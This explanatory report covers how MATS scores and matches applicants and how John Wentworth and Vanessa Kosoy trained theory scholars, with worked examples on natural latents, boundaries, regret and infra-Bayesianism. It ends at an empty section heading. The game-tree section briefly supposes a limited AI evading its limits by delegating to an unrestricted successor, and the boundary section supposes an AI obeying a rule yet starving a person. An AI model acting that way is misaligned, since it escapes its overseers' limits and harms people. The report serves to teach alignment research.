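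MATS published the formula for the Empirical track:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Mathematics is therefore 20% of 35%, or 7% of the total. Machine-learning engineering counts for 17.5%. A relevance multiplier also applies to research skills, based on how closely the applicant's experience matches the streams they are interested in. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant.

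Suppose a strong pure mathematician and a competent machine-learning engineer both choose Empirical and are marked out of 10. The mathematician gets 9 for research skills, 10 for mathematics, 2 for machine-learning engineering and 3 for software engineering. The engineer gets 6 for research skills, 5 for mathematics and 8 for both kinds of engineering. Both get 7 for soft skills. The engineer's research is directly relevant, while the mathematician's is only distantly related.

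| | Mathematician | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills after the multiplier | 9 × 0.60 = 5.4 | 6 × 1.00 = 6.0 |
| Technical execution | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| Soft skills | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Total score | 5.1 | 6.6 |

The engineer wins easily, mainly because of the multiplier. If the mathematician's research had counted as direct experience, the mathematician would have won with a total of 6.9. Cutting the mathematics mark from 10 to 5 lowers the total by only 0.35. Showing that past research is relevant therefore helps a mathematician who wants to do empirical work much more than adding more proof of mathematical ability.

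This is a reasonable way to choose people who will run experiments. It would be a poor way to choose scholars for Kosoy or ARC, but there is no evidence that MATS used it for them. The analysis does not include the Theory rubric, which may well have given mathematics more weight, and someone who chose both tracks may have done badly under one rubric and well under the other.

MATS also let some Empirical applicants through without a high enough score. Fourteen of them had results in the top 10% on CodeSignal, an online coding test, and streams ranked five of these (36%). MATS concluded that the test added clear value, because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the usual way. But those low scorers averaged 0.06, while applicants rejected on their scores averaged 1.78. Something other than a good score must have got the low scorers through, so they are an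 odd comparison group. The coding group still did better than Empirical applicants at stage 3 overall, whose rate was 19%, but with only 14 people the difference could be chance.

Even so, a direct test of skill is a sensible addition for theory, where CVs are less informative. Kosoy's problems were such a test. For Autumn 2026, MATS applicants completed track-specific evaluations in the same round as their stream applications, before a central review. A short mathematical exercise marked by a theorist would fit in that round, and would help most with people whose ability does not show in a CV or personal statement. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* notes that mentors had not yet evaluated the Summer 2026 cohort, so it was still unknown at the time of the analysis whether that cohort's scores had identified good researchers.

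### What theory mentors look for

MATS wants everyone in the Theory track to be able to work independently on open-ended questions, reason fluently in some formal discipline, and write clearly about abstract subjects. Good applicants have included mathematicians, economic theorists, formal philosophers, and theoretical physicists and computer scientists. MATS cares less about an applicant's field than about evidence that they can do hard formal work, preferably in writing that a mentor can read.

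Abram Demski's requirements, listed in MATS's *Abram Demski*, are among the most specific. Scholars must be able to read and write proofs and must know some probability theory and expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. He prefers people who also know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it made any observations. He gives less weight to a second preference, knowledge of logical induction, which is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

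Demski estimates fit as roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill", which favours balance. If each skill is marked out of 10, someone with 6 in both scores 36, while someone with 10 in one and 2 in the other scores 20, though both total 12. He does not treat this as a strict rule, and thinks someone excellent at one and weak at the other could still be an acceptable fit. But he expects a philosopher with little mathematics to struggle with proofs, and a mathematician with little philosophy to struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are worth having.

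The reason is that Demski thinks a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe, and he studies how such an argument could justify one agent in trusting another. To be useful, the argument needs assumptions that some real AI system meets and a conclusion that follows from them.

ARC puts more weight on mathematics, seeking scholars with a strong mathematical background who are excited about its approach to explaining neural networks. Another Theory stream applies singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks and other models learn. Its mentors do not expect applicants to be experts in the theory, but those who pass the first round should read about it before going further. For theoretical projects, the mentors want research experience in a field such as mathematics or physics, and by default they look for publications.

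Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, does not require applicants to have particular qualifications. According to MATS's *Richard Ngo*, he wants very clear and curious thinkers, who might show this with good blog posts or creative projects, and he expects the best candidates to have something interesting to say about his work. His stream studies groups of agents that model, threaten or merge with one another. Some of its projects are formal, such as extending results about cooperation between agents that can reason about each other's proofs, while others are closer to philosophy.

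Ngo's approach may suit people who find little else at MATS that fits them. One applicant with no PhD and no technical skills said they were looking for a mentor to supervise open-ended thinking about the nature of intelligence, but most mentors seemed to want help with specific hypotheses. Ngo's criteria still favour people who have already written something good.

In the earlier question sets, Soares, Hebbar and Kosoy gave applicants a problem and assessed their work on it, so someone with no publications could compete by answering well. Publications and blog posts are quicker to assess, but they favour people who have already had time and support for research. Mentors who rely on publications and posts could add a short problem for promising applicants with little published work.

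### Pairing scholars with mentors

In the early cohorts, applicants answered a particular mentor's questions and that mentor chose among them, so selection and matching were almost the same thing. Kidd and colleagues preferred new scholars to begin on the mentor's research agenda rather than their own, so a shared interest in that agenda mattered. By Summer 2024, mentors sent MATS a ranked list after their interviews. MATS made offers to the people at the top and moved down the list when someone declined.

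MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 people accepted offers for Summer 2026, 90 of whom had submitted a list of preferred streams. Of those 90, 40 (44%) joined their first choice, 66 in total (73%) joined one of their top three, and 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. As a share of all 108, 37% joined their first choice and 61% joined one of their top three.

These figures look good partly because they exclude people who declined an offer, some perhaps because they did not much want the stream it came from. MATS did not separate the results by track, and theory applicants probably have fewer good alternatives than empirical ones. An applicant who doesn't get into one interpretability stream may find a similar project in another, but one who wants to work on Demski's account of trust may find nothing close to it.

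Applicants could name the streams that interested them in the first stage, but many later applied to others, and mentors in some of those streams ranked them. MATS saw this as a reason to ask fewer questions about streams at the start. Theorists also have reason to read the descriptions of unfamiliar streams before making their final choice, since the same mathematical background can be useful to Demski, ARC and the singular learning theory group.

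Some matching continues after the offer. ARC assigns each scholar the mentor who best suits their skills and interests, and some scholars work with several mentors on several projects. This gives a scholar another chance if the first pairing is a poor fit. A scholar who joins a theorist working alone depends much more on the original match, although Demski allows some flexibility over the project.

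Mentors also differ on whether to look for one kind of person. Demski favours scholars who each combine philosophy and mathematics. Lee Sharkey, whose stream is on the edge of the Theory track, chose people with varied strengths for an earlier cohort and thought this worked well. Some were outstanding in one respect, and others were good all-rounders. A varied group makes most sense when scholars work together, as Wentworth's teams did, because they can make up for each other's weaknesses.

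## Training in John Wentworth's natural abstractions stream

Scholars who joined John Wentworth's stream in late 2022 attended six weeks of online workshops before the Berkeley research phase. Few of the workshops taught his theory directly. In most, scholars practised skills he thought a researcher needs, such as turning a vague idea into a definition or noticing that an experiment measures the wrong thing. He cared so much about definitions because of his theory.

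### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction is a summary that leaves out detail. The air in a room contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone predicting how it will affect a thermometer across the room needs little more than the temperature. According to Wentworth, abstraction in practice usually means summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. These summaries turn out to be much smaller than the things they summarise. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts work this way, and that many different kinds of minds would arrive at roughly the same ones.

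If the hypothesis is true, an advanced AI system probably has something close to the human concept of a diamond or a person, and its developers could look for that concept and use it to specify a goal. If it is false, a system could predict the world very well using concepts that nobody recognises. Wentworth's wider aim is to understand agency. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he discussed examples ranging from bacteria that find sugar to financial markets.

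Wentworth worked out the current mathematics after the 2022 cohorts, so their scholars did not study it in this form. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, begin with a model that explains some observations using a latent variable, a quantity the model relies on but nobody observes directly. They call the latent "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the parts of the system are independent given the latent. Someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about one part by looking at another.
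- Redundancy: each part is enough to work out the latent. If single pieces of the system contain too little information, the parts can be large groups of pieces, so that any sufficiently large subset will do.

Temperature is their standard example. Two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so either chunk is enough to determine it. The detailed states of the chunks are independent once the temperature is known.

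For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and let the latent be the probability of heads. A long run of heads suggests to an observer who doesn't know the bias that later flips will also be heads. Once the observer learns that the bias is 0.7, every flip has a 70% chance of heads, whatever came before. The flips are therefore independent given the bias, which is the mediation condition.

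Redundancy can be checked by splitting the flips into two halves. The standard error of an estimate from n flips is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the bias. It is largest when p is 0.5, so for 500 flips it is at most √(0.25/500), or about 0.022. This holds for any 500 flips, so the estimates from the two halves will usually be within about 0.06 of each other. A single flip has a standard error of up to 0.5 and gives very little information about the bias, so the parts have to be batches rather than individual flips.

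The bias meets the redundancy condition only approximately, because no finite number of flips can reveal it exactly. Rounding the bias makes it easier to determine from each batch but makes the batches less independent given the latent. If the latent records only whether the bias is above one half, 500 flips are almost always enough to determine it, but 450 heads in the first batch still makes a similar number in the second much more likely. If the latent records the bias to six decimal places, the batches are almost exactly independent given the latent, but neither batch can determine it.

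Wentworth and Lorell allow for such errors. They measure how far redundancy fails by how much uncertainty about the latent remains after seeing one part. Under their 2025 definition, the parts determine the latent at least approximately, whereas the parts only let you estimate the unrounded bias. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever there is a natural latent that the parts only let you estimate, there is also one they approximately determine, but they found a fatal flaw in the proof. About a year later they announced a new proof.

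### Why a natural latent can be translated

The main theorem concerns two people, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with their own latent, and both latents satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is natural exactly when anyone who knew Bob's latent could work out hers, whichever mediating latent Bob uses.

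One direction is fairly intuitive. Bob's latent has to contain everything the two parts have in common, or the parts wouldn't be independent given it. If Alice's latent is natural, she can read it off either part, so it is something the parts have in common, and Bob's latent must contain it.

For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, it gives him no further information about X₂. He could also use X₂. If Alice's guarantee covers both choices, her latent must be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

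The assumptions limit what this shows about AI. Alice and Bob must agree about how to divide the world into parts and about the probabilities of what they observe. An AI system that predicts something much better than people do would break the second assumption, but the theorem could still apply where their predictions agree. Natural latents also don't always exist. For example, three flips of a biased coin have none, because a single flip cannot reveal what the other two have in common.

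Everyday concepts can also fail the redundancy condition. A dog fails it if the parts are atoms, because no single atom is enough to tell that it belongs to a dog. Larger parts work better, but then someone has to specify which parts count and how large they must be. Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem doesn't show that a real AI system uses it. Wentworth and Lorell's evidence for that is empirical. For example, they point out that researchers can merge parts of separately trained neural networks and get something that works.

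### The six weeks

A scholar called Rohan described the workshops in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, which has comments by Wentworth and others. Rohan missed one workshop and was unsure whether they remembered all of another.

Scholars met four days a week on Gathertown, an online meeting space, usually for about an hour and sometimes for two. The last workshop of the third week fell on Thanksgiving, so the training ran from about 7 November to 15 December 2022.

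The first week introduced scholars to thinking independently about alignment. In one workshop, they paired up, found something about alignment they disagreed on and discussed it for ten minutes, then changed partners and found a new disagreement. Rohan found that having opinions ready was harder than it sounded. The other workshops were the alignment game tree, the ball and cup, and a programming exercise with an imaginary computer that could finish any program almost instantly.

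For the programming exercise, scholars chose a task and sketched a program for it. One task was to find the structures in a neural network that represent human concepts. Another was to write a program that could agree with a copy of itself, trained on different data, about which nearby object they were discussing. This is close to the problem behind natural abstractions, since the two copies need a shared concept without shared experience. Scholars could leave difficult parts blank, because the exercise was meant to identify what remained hard with unlimited computing power. Rohan couldn't see how to start, and so didn't reach the difficult parts.

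In week two, scholars practised running and interpreting experiments. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and analysed how its behaviour depended on its parameters. They also read summaries of machine learning papers and suggested ways each experiment might have measured something other than what the researchers intended. In *MATS Models*, Wentworth argues that an experiment designed only to test a hypothesis yields at most one bit of information, a yes or a no. He prefers experiments that let researchers look at a system in a new way, because they may then notice things they had not thought to ask about.

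In the third week, scholars practised reading and writing technical material. They read a text one sentence at a time and invented a concrete example of each important term. The first text was Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that any continuous map from a disc to itself leaves at least one point where it was. If the map rotates the disc, for example, that point is the centre. Scholars then chose a mathematical topic slightly beyond their understanding and wrote an explanation of it. A partner read the draft and described the picture it brought to mind, so the writer could compare that picture with the intended one. The last workshop covered opening sentences.

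Week four covered theory and included the exercises on boundaries and conjectures. Scholars also spent ten minutes at a time looking for unfamiliar examples of a familiar concept while a partner asked them to be more concrete. Wentworth thinks that people often fail to use a mathematical idea because they don't notice that it applies, and that searching for unfamiliar examples makes them better at noticing.

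In the fifth week, scholars moved on to strategy. After a second game tree, they looked for evidence about an alignment proposal by finding its closest real-world counterpart. One proposal is to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and Wentworth compared this to a jury trial. He considered juries' mistakes a bad sign for debate. Rohan was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best case for debate first. His caution seems right, since an AI debate could have rules and checks that a courtroom lacks. Scholars also imagined instruments that would make alignment easier and specified what one of them would measure. On the last day, they opened a blank document and wrote down everything they knew about alignment.

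Scholars spent the final week choosing a project. They answered questions about which problems mattered most, formed new groups and wrote plans, which they presented to Wentworth on a virtual stage. In the last workshop they could ask him anything. Rohan prepared by closely reading Wentworth's latest research plan and listing the beliefs it seemed to depend on.

The stream that MATS's organisers thought of as theory spent only one week in six mainly on formal work. This fits Wentworth's view that there are far too many possible theories for anyone to find a good one by thought alone, and that experiments can eliminate most of them with little effort.

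### The alignment game tree

The game tree needs two or three people and a shared document. One person lists as many proposals for aligning AI as they can. The others write objections underneath, the first person tries to fix the problems, and the others object to the fixes. The group aims for many proposals rather than a deep discussion of a few.

An unsigned example, *Alignment Game Tree*, includes a proposal for an AI system with limited resources that cares only about finishing a task within five minutes. A critic replies that the system could delegate the task to another system without those limits. The proposer suggests banning it from creating successors, but this requires defining "successor" exactly. The proposer then suggests a system that truly values doing the task within the five minutes, and the critic replies that specifying this may be as hard as aligning an AI.

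Another branch proposes training a system to develop a drive based on human values. The critic asks how anyone would know that the drive had developed, and later how they would know that it would outweigh the system's other drives. Several unrelated proposals in the document run into difficulty because they require someone either to define a concept precisely or to check what a system is really pursuing.

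In the second session, in week five, scholars looked for such repeated difficulties. Beforehand, they read parts of Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster and a series of posts criticising popular proposals. Wentworth thinks most newcomers spend years on proposals that fail for reasons they could have found early. In *MATS Models* he says that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant all ended up on essentially the same problem, ontology identification, which means finding out how an AI system's concepts correspond to human ones. Wentworth says Christiano got there within months of adopting a similar method of proposing and breaking ideas.

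That is encouraging, but it is one case, and Wentworth himself judged which problem was the important one. The reading could also influence the result, because a group that has just read Yudkowsky's objections will probably write them under every proposal, whether or not they are the real bottlenecks. A mentor could check this by having one group do the exercise before the reading and another after it.

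In Summer 2022, about 15 people worked in one document. Wentworth enjoyed the chaos, but many of the scholars complained that it was unmanageable. Groups of two or three avoid most of this problem.

### The ball and the cup

For this exercise, Wentworth set up a curved toy-car track on a table, with a metal ball at the top. The ball would roll down the track, leave the table and land somewhere along a line on the floor. Groups of two or three scholars had to say where to put a cup to catch it, ideally on the first attempt. They were online, so they asked Wentworth for measurements and he tested their answers.

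The rules in Wentworth and Lorell's *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* (2023) allow partial runs and any measurement of the ball and track, but only one complete run. The obvious approach is to calculate the ball's speed from the height of the track. Suppose the track drops 0.5 metres and the ball then falls another 0.75 metres to the rim of the cup. The fall takes √(2 × 0.75/9.81), or about 0.39 seconds.

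| Assumption about the track | Speed at the end | Distance from the table |
|---|---|---|
| No friction, and the ball slides | 3.1 m/s | 1.22 m |
| The ball rolls without slipping | 2.6 m/s | 1.04 m |

The two answers differ by nearly 20 centimetres, more than the width of most cups. A real ball may slide on the steep part and roll on the rest, and a flexible track absorbs some of its energy. A better approach is to film the ball on the last stretch of track, stop it at the bottom and work out its speed from the video. This measurement replaces the uncertain calculations about the track and leaves only the simple calculation of the fall.

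Wentworth put the overall success rate at 5–15%, with about half of the successes due to luck. One person forgot a factor of two and happened to get the right answer. People who estimated the speed from video succeeded about half the time, but he recalled only four such attempts. A 5% error in the speed moves the landing point by about 5 centimetres. One group measured the speed on video and then averaged it with the result of their energy calculation, as a compromise between two members.

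Wentworth's lesson is that people can get a new technical task right the first time if they identify the part of the problem they can't model and measure it directly. One commenter thought that, applied to AI, filming an almost complete run was like letting a dangerous system develop and cutting the power just before it did harm. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, because an almost complete test of a powerful AI system might be dangerous in a way that stopping a ball at the bottom of a track is not.

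Anyone repeating the exercise should tell participants explicitly that they may roll the ball down the whole track and catch it at the bottom. An earlier version of the rules discouraged anything too close to a complete run, and several readers thought this ruled out the best method. Wentworth changed the wording after they pointed this out.

### Defining a boundary

In the first theory workshop, scholars had to define a boundary, such as the one that separates an agent from its surroundings. They prepared by reading a post by Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, on why utility theory needs the concept. His reasons were then used to test their definitions.

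1. Groups of two or three spent about ten minutes writing a precise mathematical definition with as few assumptions as possible, and then about five minutes comparing results.
2. Everyone took one group's definition and tried to improve it or find outright mistakes.
3. They defined power or control, because the chosen definition of a boundary had relied on it.
4. They asked how boundaries relate to "boxed" AI, a system that interacts with the world only through approved channels, and what would go wrong if people relied heavily on the definition.

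A group might define a boundary, for example, by dividing the world at each moment into an inside, I, an outside, O, and a layer between them, B. B would count as a boundary if the next state of I depends only on the present states of I and B. A cell membrane roughly fits this definition, since chemicals outside the cell can affect its interior only through the membrane.

The definition is precise, but it also fits a sealed jar of water, so it is missing something if the aim was to describe the boundaries of agents. A later workshop that week offered two more checks. The first was to look for degrees of freedom, meaning anything that could change without violating the definition. Here the boundary could be almost anywhere, and nothing in the definition makes the membrane a better choice than the wall of the room. The second was to say what kind of object a boundary is and what data structure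 would represent it. Here it is a set of variables in a model of the world, so two people with different models might draw different boundaries.

Rohan found the exercise very useful and was surprised at how quickly interesting ideas appeared. None of the scholars thought they had found the right definition, but they had practised inventing and breaking definitions for an hour.

### From a definition to a conjecture

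In the conjecture workshop at the end of the same week, scholars had to make a claim about a high-level concept such as boundaries, state it mathematically and try to prove it. Wentworth had set out the method for his Summer 2022 scholars, who worked in pairs. He explains its five steps in *MATS Models*, using the example of planning a party.

1. Tell a concrete story. The host wants ten people, who could all be doing many other things that night, to be in one room.
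2. Make a claim about the story. The invitations must all give the same time and place, or the party will fail.
3. Generalise the claim. To steer part of the world into a small set of outcomes, a system's actions must consistently point in the same direction.
4. Give each thing in the claim a mathematical form. Here, many of the actions must score near the top of a scale based on how likely the party is to happen.
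5. Vary the example wherever the mathematics leaves room, and check that the claim still makes sense.

The second person is a facilitator, who restates the idea but does not add to it or argue with it. During the first two steps, the facilitator asks for a physical example whenever something is vague. In the third step, they ask what kind of thing each term refers to. Wentworth thinks almost everyone is too polite in this role and should interrupt more.

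The workshop went badly in late 2022. Many scholars turned an intuitive concept into a definition but never claimed that anything followed from it. Wentworth took the blame in a comment on Rohan's account. He had previously run the workshop with people who were selected differently and needed different help. He thought he should have stressed that a conjecture usually has one set of properties that is assumed and a second that has to be derived from the first.

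The boundary definition above can show the difference. Suppose an AI system acts at time t.

Assumed:

- The next state of the inside, I at time t + 1, depends only on I and B at time t.
- The system's action at time t changes only the outside, O.

Derived:

- The action has no effect on the inside at time t + 1.

In the proof, the probability of each next state of the inside is the sum, over all present states i and b, of P(next state | i, b) × P(i, b). By the first assumption, O does not appear in this formula. By the second, the action does not change the probabilities of i and b, so it does not change the sum.

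The first assumption alone is a definition. Adding the second assumption and the conclusion makes it a claim that someone could prove or refute. Varying the example, as in the fifth step, shows how weak the claim is. The outside at time t can affect the boundary at t + 1, which can affect the inside at t + 2, so an AI system could obey the rule and still starve a person by removing all the food nearby. Ruling that out would require stronger assumptions about what the system may do to the outside.

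Rohan couldn't think of a suitable statement quickly and ended up with one that didn't make sense, but found the workshop exciting and wanted to try it again. Mentors could make the workshop easier, at least the first time, by supplying the assumptions and asking scholars only for a conclusion.

### What was too hard or too short

Scholars had the most trouble with the main experiment in week two, which was to analyse the Hessian of their digit classifier. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives that describes how the network's error curves as its parameters change. Each eigenvector is a combination of parameter changes, and its eigenvalue measures how sharply the error curves along it. Small eigenvalues indicate changes that have little effect on the error. Scholars could instead analyse a related table of how the network's outputs change with each parameter.

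Rohan and several others didn't get far, and had the same difficulty two days later when they were supposed to interpret the results. The size of the calculation may be one reason. A network with 40,000 parameters has a Hessian with 1.6 billion entries, which takes 6.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. Someone who knows the right methods can find the most important eigenvectors without writing out the whole matrix, but a beginner is unlikely to work out how in an hour.

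Wentworth recommended two of his lectures on applied linear algebra to anyone repeating the week. He recorded them too late for this cohort, whose confusions influenced what he covered. He also suggested an optional exercise in which scholars predict the dimensions of every variable in their code and how long each part will take to run, then run it to check. This would probably have helped more before the experiment than after it.

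Wentworth agreed that many of the other exercises also needed more time. Another participant commented that they had struggled with the same ones as Rohan. Wentworth still advised people to try them all, since which exercises help depends on what someone already knows, and people are bad at guessing this from a list. That is plausible, but it makes the curriculum hard to evaluate, because any exercise that failed for one person might have helped another.

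Rohan thought the training was very good overall and most wanted to repeat the mathematical explanation, the boundary definition, the conjecture and the planning. Rohan also finished it preferring theory and writing to experiments. That is useful to learn before starting a research project, though the preference might have been different if the main experiment had been easier.

### Wentworth's other MATS cohorts

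Wentworth's Summer 2022 training lasted three weeks, half as long as the winter version. The summer scholars worked in fixed teams of three, whereas Rohan's account of the winter training mentions only pairs and small groups that changed with the exercise. Two regular summer exercises, estimating how long code takes to run and studying the style of famous scientific papers, became optional in the winter.

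He was cautious about the results even in the summer. Scholars told him that doing each workshop once was very valuable, but he had no idea how often they should repeat them or whether the skills would last. He thought he would need about a year to produce researchers with skills like his own, and by that measure, going from three weeks to six made only a small difference. In a year-long program, scholars would spend much of the extra time learning technical subjects. They would also attempt famous unsolved problems such as the Collatz conjecture, a simple question about sequences of whole numbers. Wentworth had spent at least a month on each of several such problems. He insists that people aim to solve the problem outright, because this forces them to look for a real insight instead of applying standard methods.

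Wentworth returned for Summer 2023. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil and colleagues list him among ten mentors who had also taught the previous winter. During the training phase, from 5 to 30 June, MATS gave all scholars a general course called Alignment 201 alongside their mentors' assignments. Attendance was poor, and about a quarter of scholars went to none of the four discussion meetings, probably because many mentors had set their own reading and some told scholars to give the course low priority. Wentworth's own curriculum is not on record, so it is unclear whether he fixed the conjecture workshop or gave the experiments more time.

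## Training in Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic stream

Vanessa Kosoy taught her MATS scholars one mathematical theory, the learning-theoretic agenda, whereas John Wentworth's workshops trained habits that could help with almost any research. The agenda builds on learning theory, the study of when an algorithm can learn from data and how much data it needs. Newcomers need a lot of university mathematics before they can contribute, and Kosoy and her colleagues have spent much of the time since 2023 producing material to help them catch up.

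### The guarantee Kosoy wants

In a 2023 interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy described an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses those models to make long-term plans. She wants to turn this description into a formal definition and work out its consequences. The definition has to cover people as well as machines, partly because she may want to use it to design an AI that learns what a person values.

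The eventual aim is to prove, roughly, that if the world and the user meet certain conditions, the AI system will do almost as well by the user's values as any system could. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) describes a possible design called Physicalist Superimitation, which is meant to learn the user's values reliably and act on them. It was previously called PreDCA, the proposal that one MATS applicant summarised and criticised. Kosoy calls it a hypothesised protocol, so researchers still need to prove theorems about it.

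One objection is that companies build AI with deep learning, which the agenda mostly leaves aside. Kosoy told Petillo that researchers had mainly used trial and error to find the details that make deep learning work, and that nobody has a good theory of why it works. She hopes someone will find one, so that she can add it to her own. She also argued that today's algorithms may not be the ones that lead to human-level AI, and that researchers need to define "aligned" in general terms anyway. The argument about definitions is stronger, because a good definition of alignment would be useful for any kind of system. But a guarantee about a particular learning algorithm is of little use to a company that trains its systems another way.

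In 2023 Kosoy thought that AI capable of threatening humanity's survival was probably still several decades away. MIRI, which had supported her work, had by then moved towards policy because it thought there was too little time to develop the theory. Kosoy replied that regulation could only buy time, and that researchers would still need to use that time to solve the problem. A funder who expects dangerous AI within a few years, and doubts that governments will delay it, therefore has much less reason to train people for this agenda.

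### Regret and traps

Regret measures how much an agent loses by not knowing the world in advance. Let L(π, μ) be the loss an agent should expect if it follows policy π in environment μ. Then:

Regret(π, μ) = L(π, μ) − the smallest loss that any policy could achieve in μ

An agent usually has to make some mistakes to learn. Theorists call a set of environments learnable if a single learning method can bring the average regret per step close to zero in all of them, given enough time.

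Some environments contain traps, mistakes the agent can never undo. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors and can't tell them apart. One locks behind the agent, which then loses one unit of reward on every later step, while the other carries no penalty. If the agent chooses the left door with probability p, its average regret per step is about p in the world where the left door is the trap, and about 1 − p in the world where the right door is. At least one of these numbers is 0.5 or more, so no method makes the regret small in both worlds.

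This matters for alignment because the worst mistakes a powerful AI system could make may be irreversible. A theorist who wants a guarantee has to assume there are no traps, give the agent some information about them beforehand, or accept a weaker guarantee.

### When every hypothesis is false

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) summarises the standard theory, in which an agent starts with a prior that assigns probabilities to different hypotheses about its environment. The agent can rule out false ones as it makes observations. The assumption that one of the hypotheses is true is called realizability.

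Real agents will often violate this assumption. Gelb cites no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no agent can treat every environment as possible. In an interview on AXRP (2021), Kosoy gave another reason. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each one must take less computation than the agent itself. But the agent is part of the world, so no such hypothesis can fully describe the world. There is also a paradox, because an agent that hears a prediction of its own behaviour might do the opposite.

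A learner whose hypotheses are only roughly right can do badly. Suppose a learner has only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 30% of the time or that it lands heads 70% of the time, and starts by giving each a probability of one half. The flips actually alternate strictly, starting with heads.

| Flips so far | Probability that the bias is 0.7 | Probability that the next flip is heads |
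|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Heads | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% |
| Heads, tails | 50% | 50% |

After each pair, the learner has seen equal numbers of heads and tails, so it returns to its starting beliefs. After the first flip of every pair, it assigns a 58% probability to a repeat, which never happens.

If the learner bets one unit at even odds on the second flip of each pair, it expects to gain 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 units per bet, or 8 units from 100 flips, but it loses all 50 bets. Someone who knew the pattern would have won 50 units, so the learner's regret is 100 units, or two per bet. More data doesn't help, because the evidence for the two hypotheses keeps cancelling out.

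### Hypotheses that are sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, lets a hypothesis leave some things unspecified. In the simplest version, each hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that a mixture of any two distributions in the set is also in the set, and closed means that the set includes its boundary. According to the *infra-Bayesianism* entry in nLab, an online mathematics reference, the full theory uses more general objects called infradistributions.

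For the coin, the learner could use the hypothesis that the second flip of every pair differs from the first. This hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which that is certain. It leaves the first flips unconstrained, so they could be fair, always heads, or chosen by an opponent.

The agent picks the policy whose worst expected result, across all distributions in the set, is best. Here, betting that the second flip will differ from the first wins every time under every distribution, so the agent is guaranteed 50 units from 100 flips.

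A conventional learner could also win these bets by using the single distribution in which each first flip is fair and each second flip is the opposite of the first. The two learners behave differently if they can also bet on the first flips. Suppose that before each pair, each learner may stake one unit on the first flip landing heads, and wins 1.2 units if it does. The conventional learner accepts because it expects to gain 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 units. The infra-Bayesian learner declines because it would lose the unit under some distributions in its set.

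| Learner | Total if every first flip is tails | Total if half the first flips are heads |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, accepts the extra bets | 50 − 50 = 0 | 50 + 30 − 25 = 55 |
| Infra-Bayesian, declines them | 50 | 50 |

The infra-Bayesian learner gives up 5 units when the coin is fair to protect itself when the coin is not fair. The conventional learner could add a hypothesis that first flips are usually tails, but an opponent could then choose a pattern that no hypothesis on the new list describes.

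An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one, so it doesn't have to prepare for every conceivable disaster, which would leave it hardly able to do anything. For example, one hypothesis might put an upper limit on the chance that a person has a stroke in the next few seconds. An agent that learned this hypothesis could make plans without treating an immediate stroke as certain. How pessimistic the agent is in practice depends on which hypotheses it has and how quickly it can learn them.

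Kosoy has worked on this learning problem more recently, announcing papers on LessWrong about infra-Bayesian bandits in 2024 and infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory in 2025. A bandit problem is a simple test of learning in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs.

### The reading list

Kosoy published *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* on 9 November 2023, nine days after she advertised her Winter 2023-24 stream. She had previously shared it privately because she was not sure she had found the best source for every topic.

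The main part of the list begins with eight books on mathematics and theoretical computer science, covering subjects such as computational complexity, probability and category theory, followed by seven books on the theory of AI. Kosoy selects particular chapters or parts of most of these books. The list then moves to an introductory video and six papers on reinforcement learning theory, which deals with agents that learn from rewards. The main part ends with two works on agent foundations, then the agenda itself.

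The cohort began 60 days after the list appeared, which left four days for each of its fifteen books. The list could therefore only fill gaps for applicants who already knew most of the subject. Kosoy said she had not read every entry from cover to cover, which suggests that scholars did not need to either. A sensible way to use the list is to read the chapters that the project requires.

Infra-Bayesianism was hard to learn partly because of how it was explained. Kosoy and Appel's original posts from 2020 were the standard introduction, but *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* now carries a warning that its notation is obsolete and that it is not a good place to start. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of posts on the subject, includes explanations by other people, among them a beginners' video series from 2022 and a 12,000-word explanation that Paul Rapoport wrote the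 summer before he was a MATS scholar. In March 2023 John Wentworth, another theory mentor, offered $500 for an explanation in the language of game theory.

Kosoy and Appel now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series that began in 2025. Gelb explains ordinary reinforcement learning, including regret and traps, before introducing credal sets. She then covers decision processes in which a hypothesis only partly specifies what will happen next. Early MATS scholars did not have this series, and anyone starting today should probably read it before the 2020 posts.

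### Lectures for the Winter 2024 scholars

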